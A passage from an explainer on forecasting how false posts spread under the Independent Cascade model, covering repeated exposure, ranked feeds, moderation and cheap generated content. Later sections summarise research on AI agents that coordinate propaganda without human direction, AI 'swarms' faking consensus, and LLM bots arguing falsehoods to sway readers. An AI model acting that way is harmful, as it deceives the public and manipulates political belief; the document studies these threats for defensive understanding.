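The number of reshares is much harder to forecast without a record of the page's own reshares. The AI-generated posts on X had 5.8 reposts per 10,000 impressions. If all 10,000 followers saw the video once and reshared it at that rate, the activation probability would be about 0.06 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent, and the forecast would be about 6 reshares instead of 57.

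## Repeated exposure and the assumption of independent chances

The forecasts so far have each follower getting the decoration-tax video from one account. Many people will get it from several, because people who follow one motoring page often follow others and each other. The third assumption, that each exposure is one independent chance, determines how much the extra exposures add to the predicted spread.

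### From one contact to several

Suppose Beth follows n accounts that reshare the video, each with activation probability p. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Beth reshares unless they all fail, so her probability of resharing is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.4 per cent, the formula gives 0.8 per cent for two contacts and 3.9 per cent for ten. When p is this small, the result is close to n × p, so in the model ten resharing friends are almost ten times as effective as one.

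The independence assumption rules out boredom and peer pressure, which would make later attempts weaker or stronger. It also rules out differences between followers that affect every attempt. Suppose one follower in 50 is angry about taxes and reshares with probability 20 per cent at each attempt, while the other 49 never reshare. Averaged over all followers, a single contact still succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time. But ten contacts succeed only 1.8 per cent of the time, instead of the 3.9 per cent expected under independence, because repeated attempts have no effect on people who never reshare.

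"One chance" means that Adam gets a single attempt to activate Beth, even if he reshares the video again next week or the platform shows her his reshare three times. The activation probability therefore has to include the effect of any repeats.

### Digg: more friends, hardly more votes

In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) tested the formula on Digg, a website where users submitted links to news stories and voted for those they liked. Users could list others as friends, and a friends page showed them the stories those friends had submitted or voted for. A vote therefore passed a story on to the voter's followers, much as a reshare does. The researchers collected the votes on 3,553 stories that reached Digg's front page in June 2009, along with a follower network of 279,634 accounts and about 1.7 million links.

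About 63 per cent of users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend who voted for it, so repeated exposure was normal. When exactly one friend had voted, 1.3 per cent of users voted too. With p = 1.3 per cent, the formula gives 2.6 per cent for two voting friends and about 12 per cent for ten. Additional friends barely changed the observed chance of a vote, so the formula's result was already too high at two friends and roughly ten times the observed rate at ten.

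The error grows as a story spreads. The threshold on Digg's network was about 0.6 per cent, so in the Independent Cascade model a story with a probability of 1.3 per cent could reach a large part of the site. Real cascades, counted from the submitter, averaged 156 votes. Only three passed 1,000, and the largest, about Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5 per cent of active users. The model's simulated cascades were about ten times larger than the real ones. Only probabilities in a very narrow range near the threshold gave cascades of around 500 votes, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why thousands of different stories should all fall in that range.

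Ver Steeg and colleagues first tested whether the shape of the network was responsible. They shuffled the links so that each account kept its number of friends but the tight clusters of mutual friends disappeared. Without the clusters, the threshold for a story to take off rose to 0.9 per cent, and large cascades were only moderately larger.

Their alternative, the friend saturation model, assumes that a user with at least one voting friend votes with probability p, and that further voting friends add nothing. Someone who sees the story and doesn't vote will never vote for it. They simulated 100,000 cascades under this rule. For each real story, they estimated p by dividing the number of voters by the number of users who had seen the story through a friend. When they compared simulated and real cascades with the same p, the sizes overlapped almost completely.

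The rule limits cascades because each new voter has fewer followers who have not already seen the story. Suppose every voter has 100 followers and p is 1.3 per cent. At the start, none of the followers has seen the story, so the branching factor R is 1.3 and the cascade grows. Once 80 of a typical voter's followers have seen the story and declined, R is only 0.26 and the cascade dies out. In the Independent Cascade model, those 80 people could still be persuaded.

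The counting method may explain part of the gap at ten friends. The researchers grouped voters by the number of friends who had voted before them, but non-voters by the total number of friends who voted. Someone who voted after three friends belongs to the three-friend group, even if seven more friends voted later. The ten-friend group therefore leaves out people who voted earlier, which could lower its voting rate even if all chances were independent. The comparison of cascade sizes does not rely on this count.

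Digg's design may also have weakened repeated exposure. The friends page marked a story with a badge showing how many friends had voted, so another vote changed a number but did not necessarily bring the story back to the user's attention. A platform that shows a post again after each reshare gives people more chances to notice it. Digg users also had a reason to vote that people resharing posts today lack, because votes helped push a story onto the front page. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason activation probabilities fell after about 100 votes, by which point a story had usually reached the front page. The 1.3 per cent figure comes only from stories that reached the front page, so it is probably too high for a typical story.

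Extra contacts have had diminishing effects outside Digg too. Ver Steeg and colleagues cite studies in which two recommendations for a product on Amazon rarely made someone twice as likely to buy it, and in which the chance of joining a group levelled off once 10 to 20 friends had joined. The chance of joining a group levelled off much later than the effect on Digg did, so a forecaster can't assume that one exposure is always enough to reach the maximum chance.

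### When one contact is not enough

Sociologists have described the opposite departure from independent chances. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion complex if a person needs contact with two or more active people before joining in. They distinguish the number of exposures from the number of sources. Someone may catch a cold only after meeting the same infected person several times, but that one person is enough. A worker who will strike only if several colleagues do will not be persuaded by one colleague who asks ten times.

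Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may need several sources before they act. Joining may be worthwhile only when others join, as in a strike. A behaviour may seem acceptable only once friends have adopted it, and excitement can build in a crowd. The fourth reason, credibility, matters most for false posts. A surprising story is less likely to be one person's invention if several people tell it. Centola and Macy cite urban legends as an example of this, but they also describe rumours so contagious that people pass them on at first hearing. A fake tax announcement could spread either way.

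A post can cross between two communities over a single link if one contact is enough, but it needs several links if people need two contacts. Random long-distance links, which speed up the spread of a disease, can therefore stop a complex contagion by replacing the overlapping local links it needs. However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, a 2018 reply, finds that long-distance links speed up complex contagions too if people sometimes deviate from their thresholds at random.

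Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how network shape affects the spread of a behavior among 1,528 people who had signed up for an online health community. He randomly assigned them to clustered or random networks and gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies." People had the same number of buddies in both kinds of network, but a person's buddies shared buddies with one another in the clustered networks and rarely did in the random ones. One person in each network started the spread, and whenever someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join.

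On average, 54 per cent of people registered in the clustered networks and 38 per cent in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If each invitation had an independent chance of success, the random networks would have had the advantage, because in clusters more invitations go to people who have already registered. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation had a smaller effect, and further invitations had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

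Each network had at most 144 people, and participants could not talk to their buddies or learn who they were. Registering for a forum also takes more effort than resharing a video. Centola expects people to need more reinforcement for more demanding behaviour, which suggests they need less to reshare a video.

Twitter data from the same period are closer to the forecaster's question. In *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics* (2011), Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg studied the 500 most widely used hashtags in more than three billion tweets. They defined a user's contacts as the people that user had mentioned in at least three tweets. Among users who had not yet used a hashtag but had k contacts who had, they calculated the share who used it before another contact did.

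If chances were independent, this share would be the same for every k, because each new contact would succeed with probability p. But the average curve rose to a peak at two to four contacts and then fell. We would expect the rise if people wanted some confirmation. The fall resembles the saturation on Digg, although it could also occur because the people most inclined to use a hashtag do so early, so those who remain at higher k are less inclined to use it.

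The curve fell more slowly for political hashtags, so further contacts kept more of their effect. For conversational hashtags such as #cantlivewithout, the curve peaked high and then dropped quickly. The first 500 users of a political hashtag were also more closely connected, forming about 935 triangles of mutual contacts compared with 384 for hashtags in general. Romero and colleagues connect both findings to complex contagion, since people who use a political hashtag publicly take a side and may annoy their friends.

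The curves may partly reflect similarity rather than influence, because people with four politically active contacts probably care more about politics than people with one. The sample includes only successful hashtags, and using a hashtag means writing one's own post. Still, the decoration-tax video is political, so the findings give a reason to expect repeated exposure to matter more for it than for a joke.

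### Which way the forecast errs

The table compares three rules for a follower whose first resharing contact has a 0.4 per cent chance of succeeding. In the last column, we assume for illustration that each later contact has a 1.2 per cent chance.

| Contacts who reshared | Independent chances | Saturation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
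| 10 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 10.7% |

The rules give the same result when only one of a person's contacts reshares the post, so the choice between them matters little for a small cascade among people who don't know each other, but it does matter in a close community, where most people get a post several times. If a forecaster estimates p from people with one resharing contact, the Independent Cascade model forecasts too many reshares under saturation and too few under reinforcement.

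The errors reverse if the forecaster estimates p in a close community and applies it to scattered followers. Suppose everyone in a motoring club has five resharing contacts. Under reinforcement, 5.1 per cent of members reshare, so the forecaster estimates p at about 1 per cent, two and a half times the true value for someone with one such contact. Under saturation, 0.4 per cent reshare, so the estimate is 0.08 per cent, a fifth of the true value.

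A forecaster can drop the third assumption by replacing p with a measured curve. Romero and colleagues did this when they simulated hashtags, making each further contact's chance of success depend on how many had already tried and failed. Only platforms have the exposure counts needed to measure such a curve for new posts. A forecaster who used one could no longer flip the coins in advance and, if the curve rises, might also lose the 63 per cent guarantee for choosing seeds.

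### Ten accounts with one operator

Suppose Beth follows ten automated accounts that one person controls, and that person decides whether all ten post the decoration-tax claim. The posts are not independent, because they depend on that one decision. If the decision is a coin flip, Beth sees ten posts or none. A forecaster who wrongly assumes ten separate coin flips would predict about five.

This mistake barely changes the average forecast. If each post Beth sees has a 0.4 per cent chance of getting her to reshare, her overall chance of resharing is 1.96 per cent when one decision controls all ten accounts and 1.98 per cent when the accounts decide separately. The common source has a larger effect on the range of outcomes, because many followers will see either the whole campaign or none of it.

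A larger error can come from how Beth reads the posts. Ten accounts run by one operator are no better evidence for the tax than a single account, but Beth may not know this. If she takes them for ten people who each heard the news, Centola and Macy's credibility effect may apply, and the reinforcement column would be the better guide. If she notices that all ten use the same sentences, further posts probably add nothing and may make her suspicious.

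Generative AI could make it harder to notice that several posts come from one source, because a program can write the same claim in ten different styles. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could create a "synthetic consensus" by planting a claim in many communities and liking each other's posts. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They say the resulting harms depend on factors such as how platforms rank and moderate posts.

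An operator can create apparent agreement without a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from groups of fake personas run by people. The important difference for the forecast is whether readers recognise that the messages share a source, and a person running ten well-written personas might hide this as well as a swarm.

### Simulated agents and real readers

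The most detailed experiment on coordinating agents contained no human users. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 AI agents, all running on the same language model. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half leaning towards the campaign's views and half against, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election.

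In one version, the operators knew only their goal, and 82 per cent of their reshares went to one another's posts. In a second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates, and the share rose to 96 per cent. In a third, they also met regularly to agree on a strategy, and the share was 94 per cent. The agents therefore needed no human direction to start promoting each other's posts.

Coordination also increased reshares from the simulated ordinary users, from 0.75 per operator post when the operators had only a shared goal to 1.02 when they knew their teammates and 1.19 when they met regularly. The average cascade grew from 3.8 posts to 4.3 and 4.6, but these figures also include the operators' own reshares and comments. The mix of users who responded hardly changed, so the operators did not reach a more varied audience.

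Orlando and colleagues also counted how many of the operators' hashtag posts each simulated user had seen before first using the hashtag. More than 80 per cent of sympathetic users who adopted it did so by the tenth exposure, while opposed users needed more. Independent chances can produce this difference without complex contagion, because people with a lower activation probability need more exposures on average.

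The simulated resharing rates are weak evidence of how people reshare. A random draw with a fixed threshold helped decide which actions each agent took, and a language model wrote the content. The researchers ran each version three times, used one hashtag, and note that a group of 50 agents soon runs out of new links to form. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports consistent results in a later run with 500 agents. In the article, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that the study was only a simulation.

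In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) tested AI-written comments on 176 people in the United States. Participants saw true and false political news stories, each with three comments by other people. One group saw only these comments. A second group also saw three comments by AI bots that argued the opposite of the truth, and a third also saw three bot replies to the human comments. The researchers had told participants that they were reviewing the stories with other workers from the same recruitment site, so they had reason to think the bots were people.

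Both kinds of bot message made participants worse at telling true stories from false ones. They also made participants less willing to share true stories, with a larger effect from separate comments than from replies. But they did not significantly change willingness to share false stories, even though the bots insisted that these were true. Apparent agreement thus affected belief but did not measurably increase sharing, which is what the Independent Cascade model counts. The experiment measured stated intentions on a seven-point scale and used only three bot messages per story, so it does not show how more messages would affect actual reshares.

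The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign was an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. In research cited by Schroeder and colleagues, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the campaign's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The campaign predates generative AI and people ran its accounts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits on cost and speed that those operators faced.

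The choice of rule matters most when exposure is this concentrated. Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 exposures. If 1,000 people see one post each, the forecast is four reshares under all three rules in the table. If 100 people see posts from ten accounts each, the forecast is still about four under independent chances, but 0.4 under saturation and 11 under reinforcement. A forecaster who knows only the total number of exposures cannot choose between these figures.

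## Feeds that show posts to people who do not follow the author

The fourth assumption, that posts travel only along known links, limits how many accounts a post can reach. The decoration-tax page has 10,000 followers, and the forecast is 57 reshares by people with about 75 followers each, or about 4,300 followers in total. If the assumption holds, at most 14,300 accounts will see the video on average. A ranked feed can show it to more accounts than that before anyone reshares it.

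### How a ranked feed chooses posts

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, there are far more posts available than they could scroll through. The platform gathers candidate posts from friends and followed accounts, as well as from strangers. It predicts how the user would respond to each post and combines the predictions into a score, which largely determines the order. The predictions in Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* include how likely the user is to like, comment on, reshare or skip a post, or send it to someone in a direct message.

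A recommender can use a video's content to find viewers who do not follow its author. According to Business Today's *Can't stop doomscrolling on Instagram* (2026), Meta uses language models to identify the topic and tone of public posts and Reels (its short videos). It combines the results with records of what each user has watched to the end, liked or replayed. A video about taxes can therefore reach people who often watch such videos, even if its author has no followers.

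Instagram also offers a "Following" view, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. For someone who uses only that view, the fourth assumption is roughly true.

### How much viewing comes from unfollowed accounts

The best figures are for Facebook, where 36.6 per cent of views in US feeds in the second quarter of 2026 were of posts recommended from sources the viewer had no connection to, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Posts from friends, joined groups and followed pages made up 49.6 per cent, and the rest came from smaller products such as events and from logging discrepancies. The recommended share was 39.0 per cent in the first quarter. At the end of 2021 it was 10.7 per cent, as The Cryptonomist reported at the time. These figures leave out advertisements and anything people watch outside the main feed. They count a view when a post fills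 at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, according to the report's companion guide.

The evidence for Instagram is older or less direct. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2023 that about 40 per cent of what people saw on Instagram was content that AI recommended from accounts they did not follow, DNA India reported. The share is probably higher now. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Reels, which come largely from recommendations, took up 51 per cent of the time people spent on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta apps lose 5% of downloads*.

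Lower figures for friends' content come from an antitrust case against Meta. A US court found in November 2025 that Americans spent 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. In its appeal brief, Meta put friends' posts at under 15 per cent of the Facebook feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (2026). We can't subtract these figures from 100 to get the share from unfollowed accounts, because people also follow celebrities, newspapers and pages. Meta also had a reason to emphasise low figures, since it was arguing that its apps compete with TikTok and YouTube. In its viewing report, Meta put friends' posts at 20.2 per cent of US Facebook feed views in the second quarter, which is hard to reconcile with "under 15 per cent", though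 the two figures may measure different things.

TikTok's main feed often recommends videos from accounts the user does not follow. The journalist Lauren Feiner reported the only figure from the trial, which is that people view about 1 per cent of their TikTok videos in the friends tab, but followed accounts also appear in the main feed. There seems to be no comparable public figure for X, only the high ratio of impressions to followers among AI-generated misleading posts.

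The share for a single post can be far from any of these averages. Facebook's 36.6 per cent covers both a cousin's holiday photographs, which strangers hardly ever see, and public videos that may get nearly all their views from strangers. Multiplying the decoration-tax page's expected views by the average ratio would probably give a forecast that was far too low if the feed showed the video to many strangers, and too high if it did not.

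Suppose Facebook recommends the video to 90,000 strangers, who reshare it at 0.2 per cent, half the followers' rate. They add 180 direct reshares to the followers' 40. If each reshare still leads to 0.3 more on average, the total is 220/0.7, or about 314 reshares, compared with 57 without the recommendation.

Ignoring the recommendations also inflates the estimate of the activation probability. A forecaster who sees 220 direct reshares and 10,000 followers would put the probability at 2.2 per cent. For ordinary accounts with 75 followers, that gives a branching factor R of 1.65, well above the threshold, when the true R is 0.3. The model would then forecast that the next video could spread through much of the network.

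### Broadcasts and long chains

A video can reach 10,000 people if a feed shows one account's post to all of them, or if a hundred people with a hundred followers each reshare it, one after another. The long chain is much less likely. At an activation probability of 0.4 per cent, R is 0.4 for accounts of this size, and a cascade that starts from one of them almost never reaches a hundred accounts. Even at R = 0.9, only about 1.7 per cent of cascades do.

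Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that distinguishes the two. They draw each cascade as a tree that connects every account to the one it got the post from. For a tree of n accounts, with d(i,j) the number of steps between accounts i and j, structural virality is the average distance over all pairs:

ν = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i,j)

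If everyone reshares directly from one account, nearly every pair of accounts is two steps apart, so structural virality (ν) is just under 2 however large the broadcast. In a single chain of n accounts, ν is (n + 1)/3, so it grows with the length of the chain. The decoration-tax cascade so far has 53 accounts, made up of the page, 40 direct resharers and 12 others. If each of those 12 got the video from a different direct resharer, ν is 2.4, compared with 18 for a chain of 53.

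Goel and colleagues considered using the length of the longest chain instead, but one long branch would make a huge broadcast look viral. The average distance from the original post can also mislead, because it is high when a post passes through a few people before a celebrity broadcasts it.

Goel and colleagues traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012, each started by a post that linked to a popular site for news, videos, images or petitions. The average cascade had 1.3 accounts. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 accounts, and they studied these 219,855 in detail. Among images and videos, even cascades of 10,000 reposts or more had a median structural virality below 3. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, roughly that of a branching tree three or four generations deep. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated for images and videos, and only weakly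 related for news. They concluded that a post's popularity depends mainly on its largest single broadcast. But in a sample of cascades with between 100 and 1,000 accounts each, structural virality ranged from about 2 to 34.

Broadcasts are consistent with the Independent Cascade model, since a seed with a million followers can produce one. Goel and colleagues simulated essentially this model, with one activation probability for all links, on an artificial network of 25 million accounts. When follower counts were very unequal and R averaged about 0.5, the simulation roughly reproduced how rare large cascades are, their typical structural virality, and the weak relation between structural virality and size. It did not reproduce the variety of shapes among cascades of the same size, even when some posts were more infectious than others.

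The data predate today's feeds. A Twitter timeline then contained posts by followed accounts and posts those accounts had retweeted, so a forecaster could use the follower graph to identify a broadcast's audience. Nobody outside the platform can look up a recommended post's audience in advance.

The method for building the trees would also fail now. Goel and colleagues matched each repost with an earlier one by an account that the person followed, and if there was none, they counted the person as the start of a new cascade. They estimated that this found the right source in about 95 per cent of cases. If a feed recommended a video to 90,000 strangers and 180 of them reshared it, the same rule would split most of those 180 into separate cascades of one or two accounts, and the spread would look negligible.

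### The AI Forensics audit

In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics tested how often TikTok and Instagram showed people AI-generated images and videos they had not asked for. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched both platforms in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, with translations. Two people judged each of the top 30 results without seeing its labels or hashtags.

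About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and over 80 per cent of that imagery was photorealistic. The Instagram results contained only 13 different AI-generated posts. The researchers also examined 153 accounts that produce AI content at scale, which they call "Agentic AI Accounts". They classify an account this way if its ten most recent posts are all AI-generated. Such accounts had posted 121 of the 140 different AI-generated videos in the TikTok results.

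Stanusch and colleagues searched from newly created accounts, so these videos could appear without follower links. The audit did not measure how many people used these searches or watched each result, so a quarter of the top results can't be read as a quarter of views. The researchers chose search results over feeds because feeds depend on what each user has watched, so the findings may not apply to feeds. They also chose the hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, which probably raised the share.

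TikTok users shared the AI-generated videos about 1.15 times as often as the others. This figure counts uses of the share button, which can send a link to a friend in a messaging app, so it is not a count of public reshares. In a passage from the Meta case quoted in *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Judge James Boasberg described people scrolling through recommended content and then sharing it "as a private message". Such a message, which public reshare counts would miss, can activate someone who does not follow the sender. It may also affect ranking, since Instagram predicts how likely users are to send a post.

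*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, gives better evidence of reach. It tracked 354 such accounts on TikTok from mid-August to mid-September 2025. Together the accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 views per post. Accounts that gained more followers also tended to gain more views, but the correlation was 0.44, so follower growth accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in views.

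The average is not typical of AI-generated videos because the researchers' method could find only accounts that TikTok recommended. They watched AI videos to the end on a new TikTok account, skipped everything else, and noted whose videos the feed then showed.

### Adding an outside source to the model

A defender of the Independent Cascade model can accept all this and extend the model, most simply by adding an artificial account that is always active and has a link to every real account. The activation probability on each of these links is the chance that the feed shows the post to that person multiplied by the chance that the person then reshares it. The result is still an Independent Cascade model, so the coin-flipping argument and the 63 per cent guarantee still apply. For the decoration-tax video, the artificial account would supply the 180 extra reshares, and the forecast of 314 would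 be right.

Pacuk, Sankowski and colleagues (2016), in *There is something beyond the Twitter network*, tested a version of this idea on 7.7 million new hashtags from May 2013 and a network of 71 million accounts, linked by who had retweeted, replied to or mentioned whom. In their basic model, each person gets one chance to pass on a hashtag, when they first see it, which resembles the saturation rule from Digg. In a second model, the probability of passing it on shrinks with each round. A third model also adds a random number of new sources in every round to represent mass media, private conversations and any other influence from outside the network.

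They measured each model's error as the largest gap between the predicted and real cumulative distributions of cascade size. The gap was 4.5 percentage points for the basic model, 2.1 with shrinking probabilities, and 1.2 when outside sources were also added. The best fit had one new outside source about every five rounds. Adding outside sources also lowered the estimated probability of passing a hashtag on in the first round from 13.6 to 12.2 per cent, which suggests that some outside arrivals had been miscounted as spread through followers, as in the 2.2 per cent error above.

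This improvement helps a forecaster less than its size suggests. Pacuk and colleagues note that the smallest cascades largely determine the measure, since 76 per cent of real cascades had only one account, so halving the gap is weak evidence of a better fit to the rare large ones. Adding a parameter also usually improves a fit, although the best values for the three models were the same in both halves of the data. Most importantly, the researchers estimated the rate of new sources from cascades that had already happened. That rate is an average over millions of hashtags, and the model places the sources at random, whereas a ranked feed picks the people most likely to respond.

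For a single video, the rate depends on how earlier viewers behave. Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 strangers and then to 100,000 more if at least five of the first group reshare it. (Real ranking rules are more complicated and mostly secret.) The results depend strongly on the strangers' activation probability:

| Activation probability | Chance of the second showing | Average reshares by strangers |
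|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 18% | 58 |
| 0.4% | 37% | 152 |
| 0.5% | 56% | 285 |

Raising the probability by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, nearly doubles the average. Any one video gets either a handful of reshares from strangers or several hundred. Likes can also matter if the ranking counts them, which may help AI-generated posts because they have a high ratio of likes to reshares.

The coin-flipping argument also fails under a rule like this, because whether the feed shows Beth the video depends on what 1,000 other people did. A forecaster could still simulate the process from start to finish, but would need to know the platform's rule. The 63 per cent guarantee might fail as well, because a fifth reshare that triggers the second showing adds far more viewers than the first four.

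The model could instead represent recommendations as extra links between accounts, so that each reshare might show the post to strangers. If each reshare of the decoration-tax video also reached 150 strangers, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of resharing it, R would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 and the forecast from 57 to 400. This version needs a probability for nearly every pair of accounts, or about a trillion numbers on a platform with a million users, and only the platform has the data to estimate them.

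Even the platform's own numbers go out of date when its ranking changes. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) credits changes to Facebook's ranking in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7 per cent rise in views of unpaid posts and videos. If that rise had applied evenly to every link, it would have raised every R by 7 per cent without any change in what people posted.

### Moderation and copying during the spread

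Platforms also change the network while a post is spreading. Facebook removes posts that break its rules and pose a real risk of harm, and ranks other objectionable posts lower. In the model, removal cancels the remaining attempts to spread the post, while demotion lowers the chance that a follower sees it. If Facebook halved that chance for everyone after the first 40 reshares of the decoration-tax video, R would fall to 0.15 and the total from 57 to 47. For a video with R = 0.9, the same demotion would cut the total from 400 to 73. Demotion therefore prevents more reshares when the forecast without it is larger.

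Labels affect the other part of the activation probability, the chance that a viewer reshares. Community Notes roughly halved new reposts on X once they appeared. Labels that mark a post as AI-generated may have much less effect, because they identify how the post was made without marking it as false. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok in June 2025. That comparison is weak because creators had added all but one of the labels themselves, and creators who label their videos may differ from those who don't.

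To include any of these measures, a forecaster needs to know when they will happen, but the model's rounds have no fixed length. Some of the Twitter cascades in Goel and colleagues' sample finished within an hour and others took three days, although all were broadly similar in size. A removal after six hours would have come too late for the fast ones. Moderators also react to popularity, so the timing of their actions depends on the spread the forecaster is trying to predict.

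A platform may remove an account very late, and removal may not end the spread. The TikTok account realscarytok, which posted invented news stories, had about 85 million views on 1,333 videos by mid-September 2025 but became inaccessible only on October 17. Its owner had at least two other accounts. Another account, which specialised in AI videos of explosions, disappeared and then seemed to return under a new name and re-upload its old videos. In a follower network, the owner would have to rebuild an audience from nothing, but a ranked feed can show a new account's videos to people who do not follow it.

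A post can also gain a new audience when someone with followers promotes it. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a campaign in which engagement ranged from very little to hundreds of thousands of views per video. Besides fake accounts, the campaign appeared to involve local influencers who had already taken pro-Russian positions and who widened its reach.

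When someone copies a post to another platform, both the network and the activation probabilities change. Stanusch and colleagues traced a TikTok video of a nuclear-like explosion to a YouTube channel that specialises in AI-generated explosions. The YouTube version carried a disclosure that it was synthetic, but the TikTok copy did not, and its uploader presented it as real footage from Iran. The rate at which YouTube viewers shared an openly artificial explosion would be a poor estimate of how often TikTok users shared what they took to be news of a war.

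## What changes when a post costs almost nothing to make

The Independent Cascade model has no variable for what a post costs to make, so the calculation is the same for a video that took a film crew a month and one that took a program a minute. Cheap generation therefore can't contradict the model directly, but it changes how many posts, versions of a post and accounts the forecaster has to include. Under the fifth assumption, that posts do not affect one another's spread, the forecaster can model each post separately and add up the results.

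### Content, accounts and audiences

Someone who wants to spread a false story needs content, accounts to publish it and an audience. Generative AI has cut the cost of producing content far more than the cost of reaching an audience.

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, estimated the monthly price of producing ten news articles a day. A Chinese content service charges about $15 per article, or $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini model produces the same number for $0.30, or a tenth of a cent each. In experiments with 2,340 people, participants mistook the output of most models released since 2022 for human writing more than half the time. They judged text from the two best models, Gemini and Llama 3, to be human more often than text that people had written. The newest model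 in the study dates from April 2024.

At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week. If all of those items had been articles, Gemini could now write a week's output for about a dollar.

New accounts are cheap too. Platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell those codes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost $0.10 on average in the UK in the year to July 2025, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. At the lower success rate, a thousand British accounts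 would still cost less than $500.

However, an account with no followers has nobody to activate, and a real audience is harder to buy. The Cambridge article cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought roughly 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Fake views may make a post look popular to real users or lead a ranking algorithm to promote it, but fake viewers don't pass the post on to anyone.

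An operator can reach an audience by buying advertising, spending years building a following, or taking over someone else's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company has banned, describes a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that used to be called "Farmtown5". The change of name suggests that a Russian operation acquired the page from an unrelated supplier. OpenAI also found proposals for influence campaigns in Africa. One included local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

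### Many posts as separate chances

Suppose each fake post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking off, meaning that its reshares pass a high threshold chosen by the forecaster. If posts are independent, the probability that at least one of n posts takes off is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 9.5 per cent for 100 posts, 63 per cent for 1,000 and nearly 100 per cent for 10,000. Lowering the cost of a post doesn't change its chance of taking off, but someone who can afford 1,000 posts will probably have at least one that does.

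The price of content determines who can afford 1,000 attempts, which cost $15,000 at $15 an article and $1 at a tenth of a cent an article.

The 1 in 1,000 rate is an illustration, but real rates can be of that order. Among the billion Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012 discussed earlier, about one in 4,000 reached 100 accounts. At that rate, 1,000 posts have a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one such cascade. This assumes that the extra posts come from accounts with an audience. If nobody follows an account, 1,000 posts from it have almost no chance of producing such a cascade unless a ranked feed shows one of them to other users.

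The success of different posts can also depend on the same conditions. Suppose the public is interested in invented taxes in an average of one month out of 20. In that month each post has a 2 per cent chance of spreading widely, and in the other 19 it has none, so the average is still 1 in 1,000. If an operator publishes 1,000 posts in a single month, the chance of at least one success is 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if posts succeed independently, and publishing more that month cannot raise it. Spreading the 1,000 posts evenly over 20 months raises the chance to 48 per cent, if public interest in each month is independent of the others.

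The expected number of successes is one per 1,000 posts in all these cases, so a forecaster who wants only the average can ignore shared luck, but an official worried about one large cascade has to account for it.

### Testing variants

Cheap content also lets an operator make several versions of a claim and keep the one that spreads best. Suppose one version in ten has a branching factor R of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5. By the formula 1/(1 − R), a cascade from one ordinary account averages 10 active accounts when R is 0.9 and 2 when R is 0.5, counting the account that posted. A version picked at random averages 2.8. Ten versions have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one with an R of 0.9, so the best of the ten averages 7.2.

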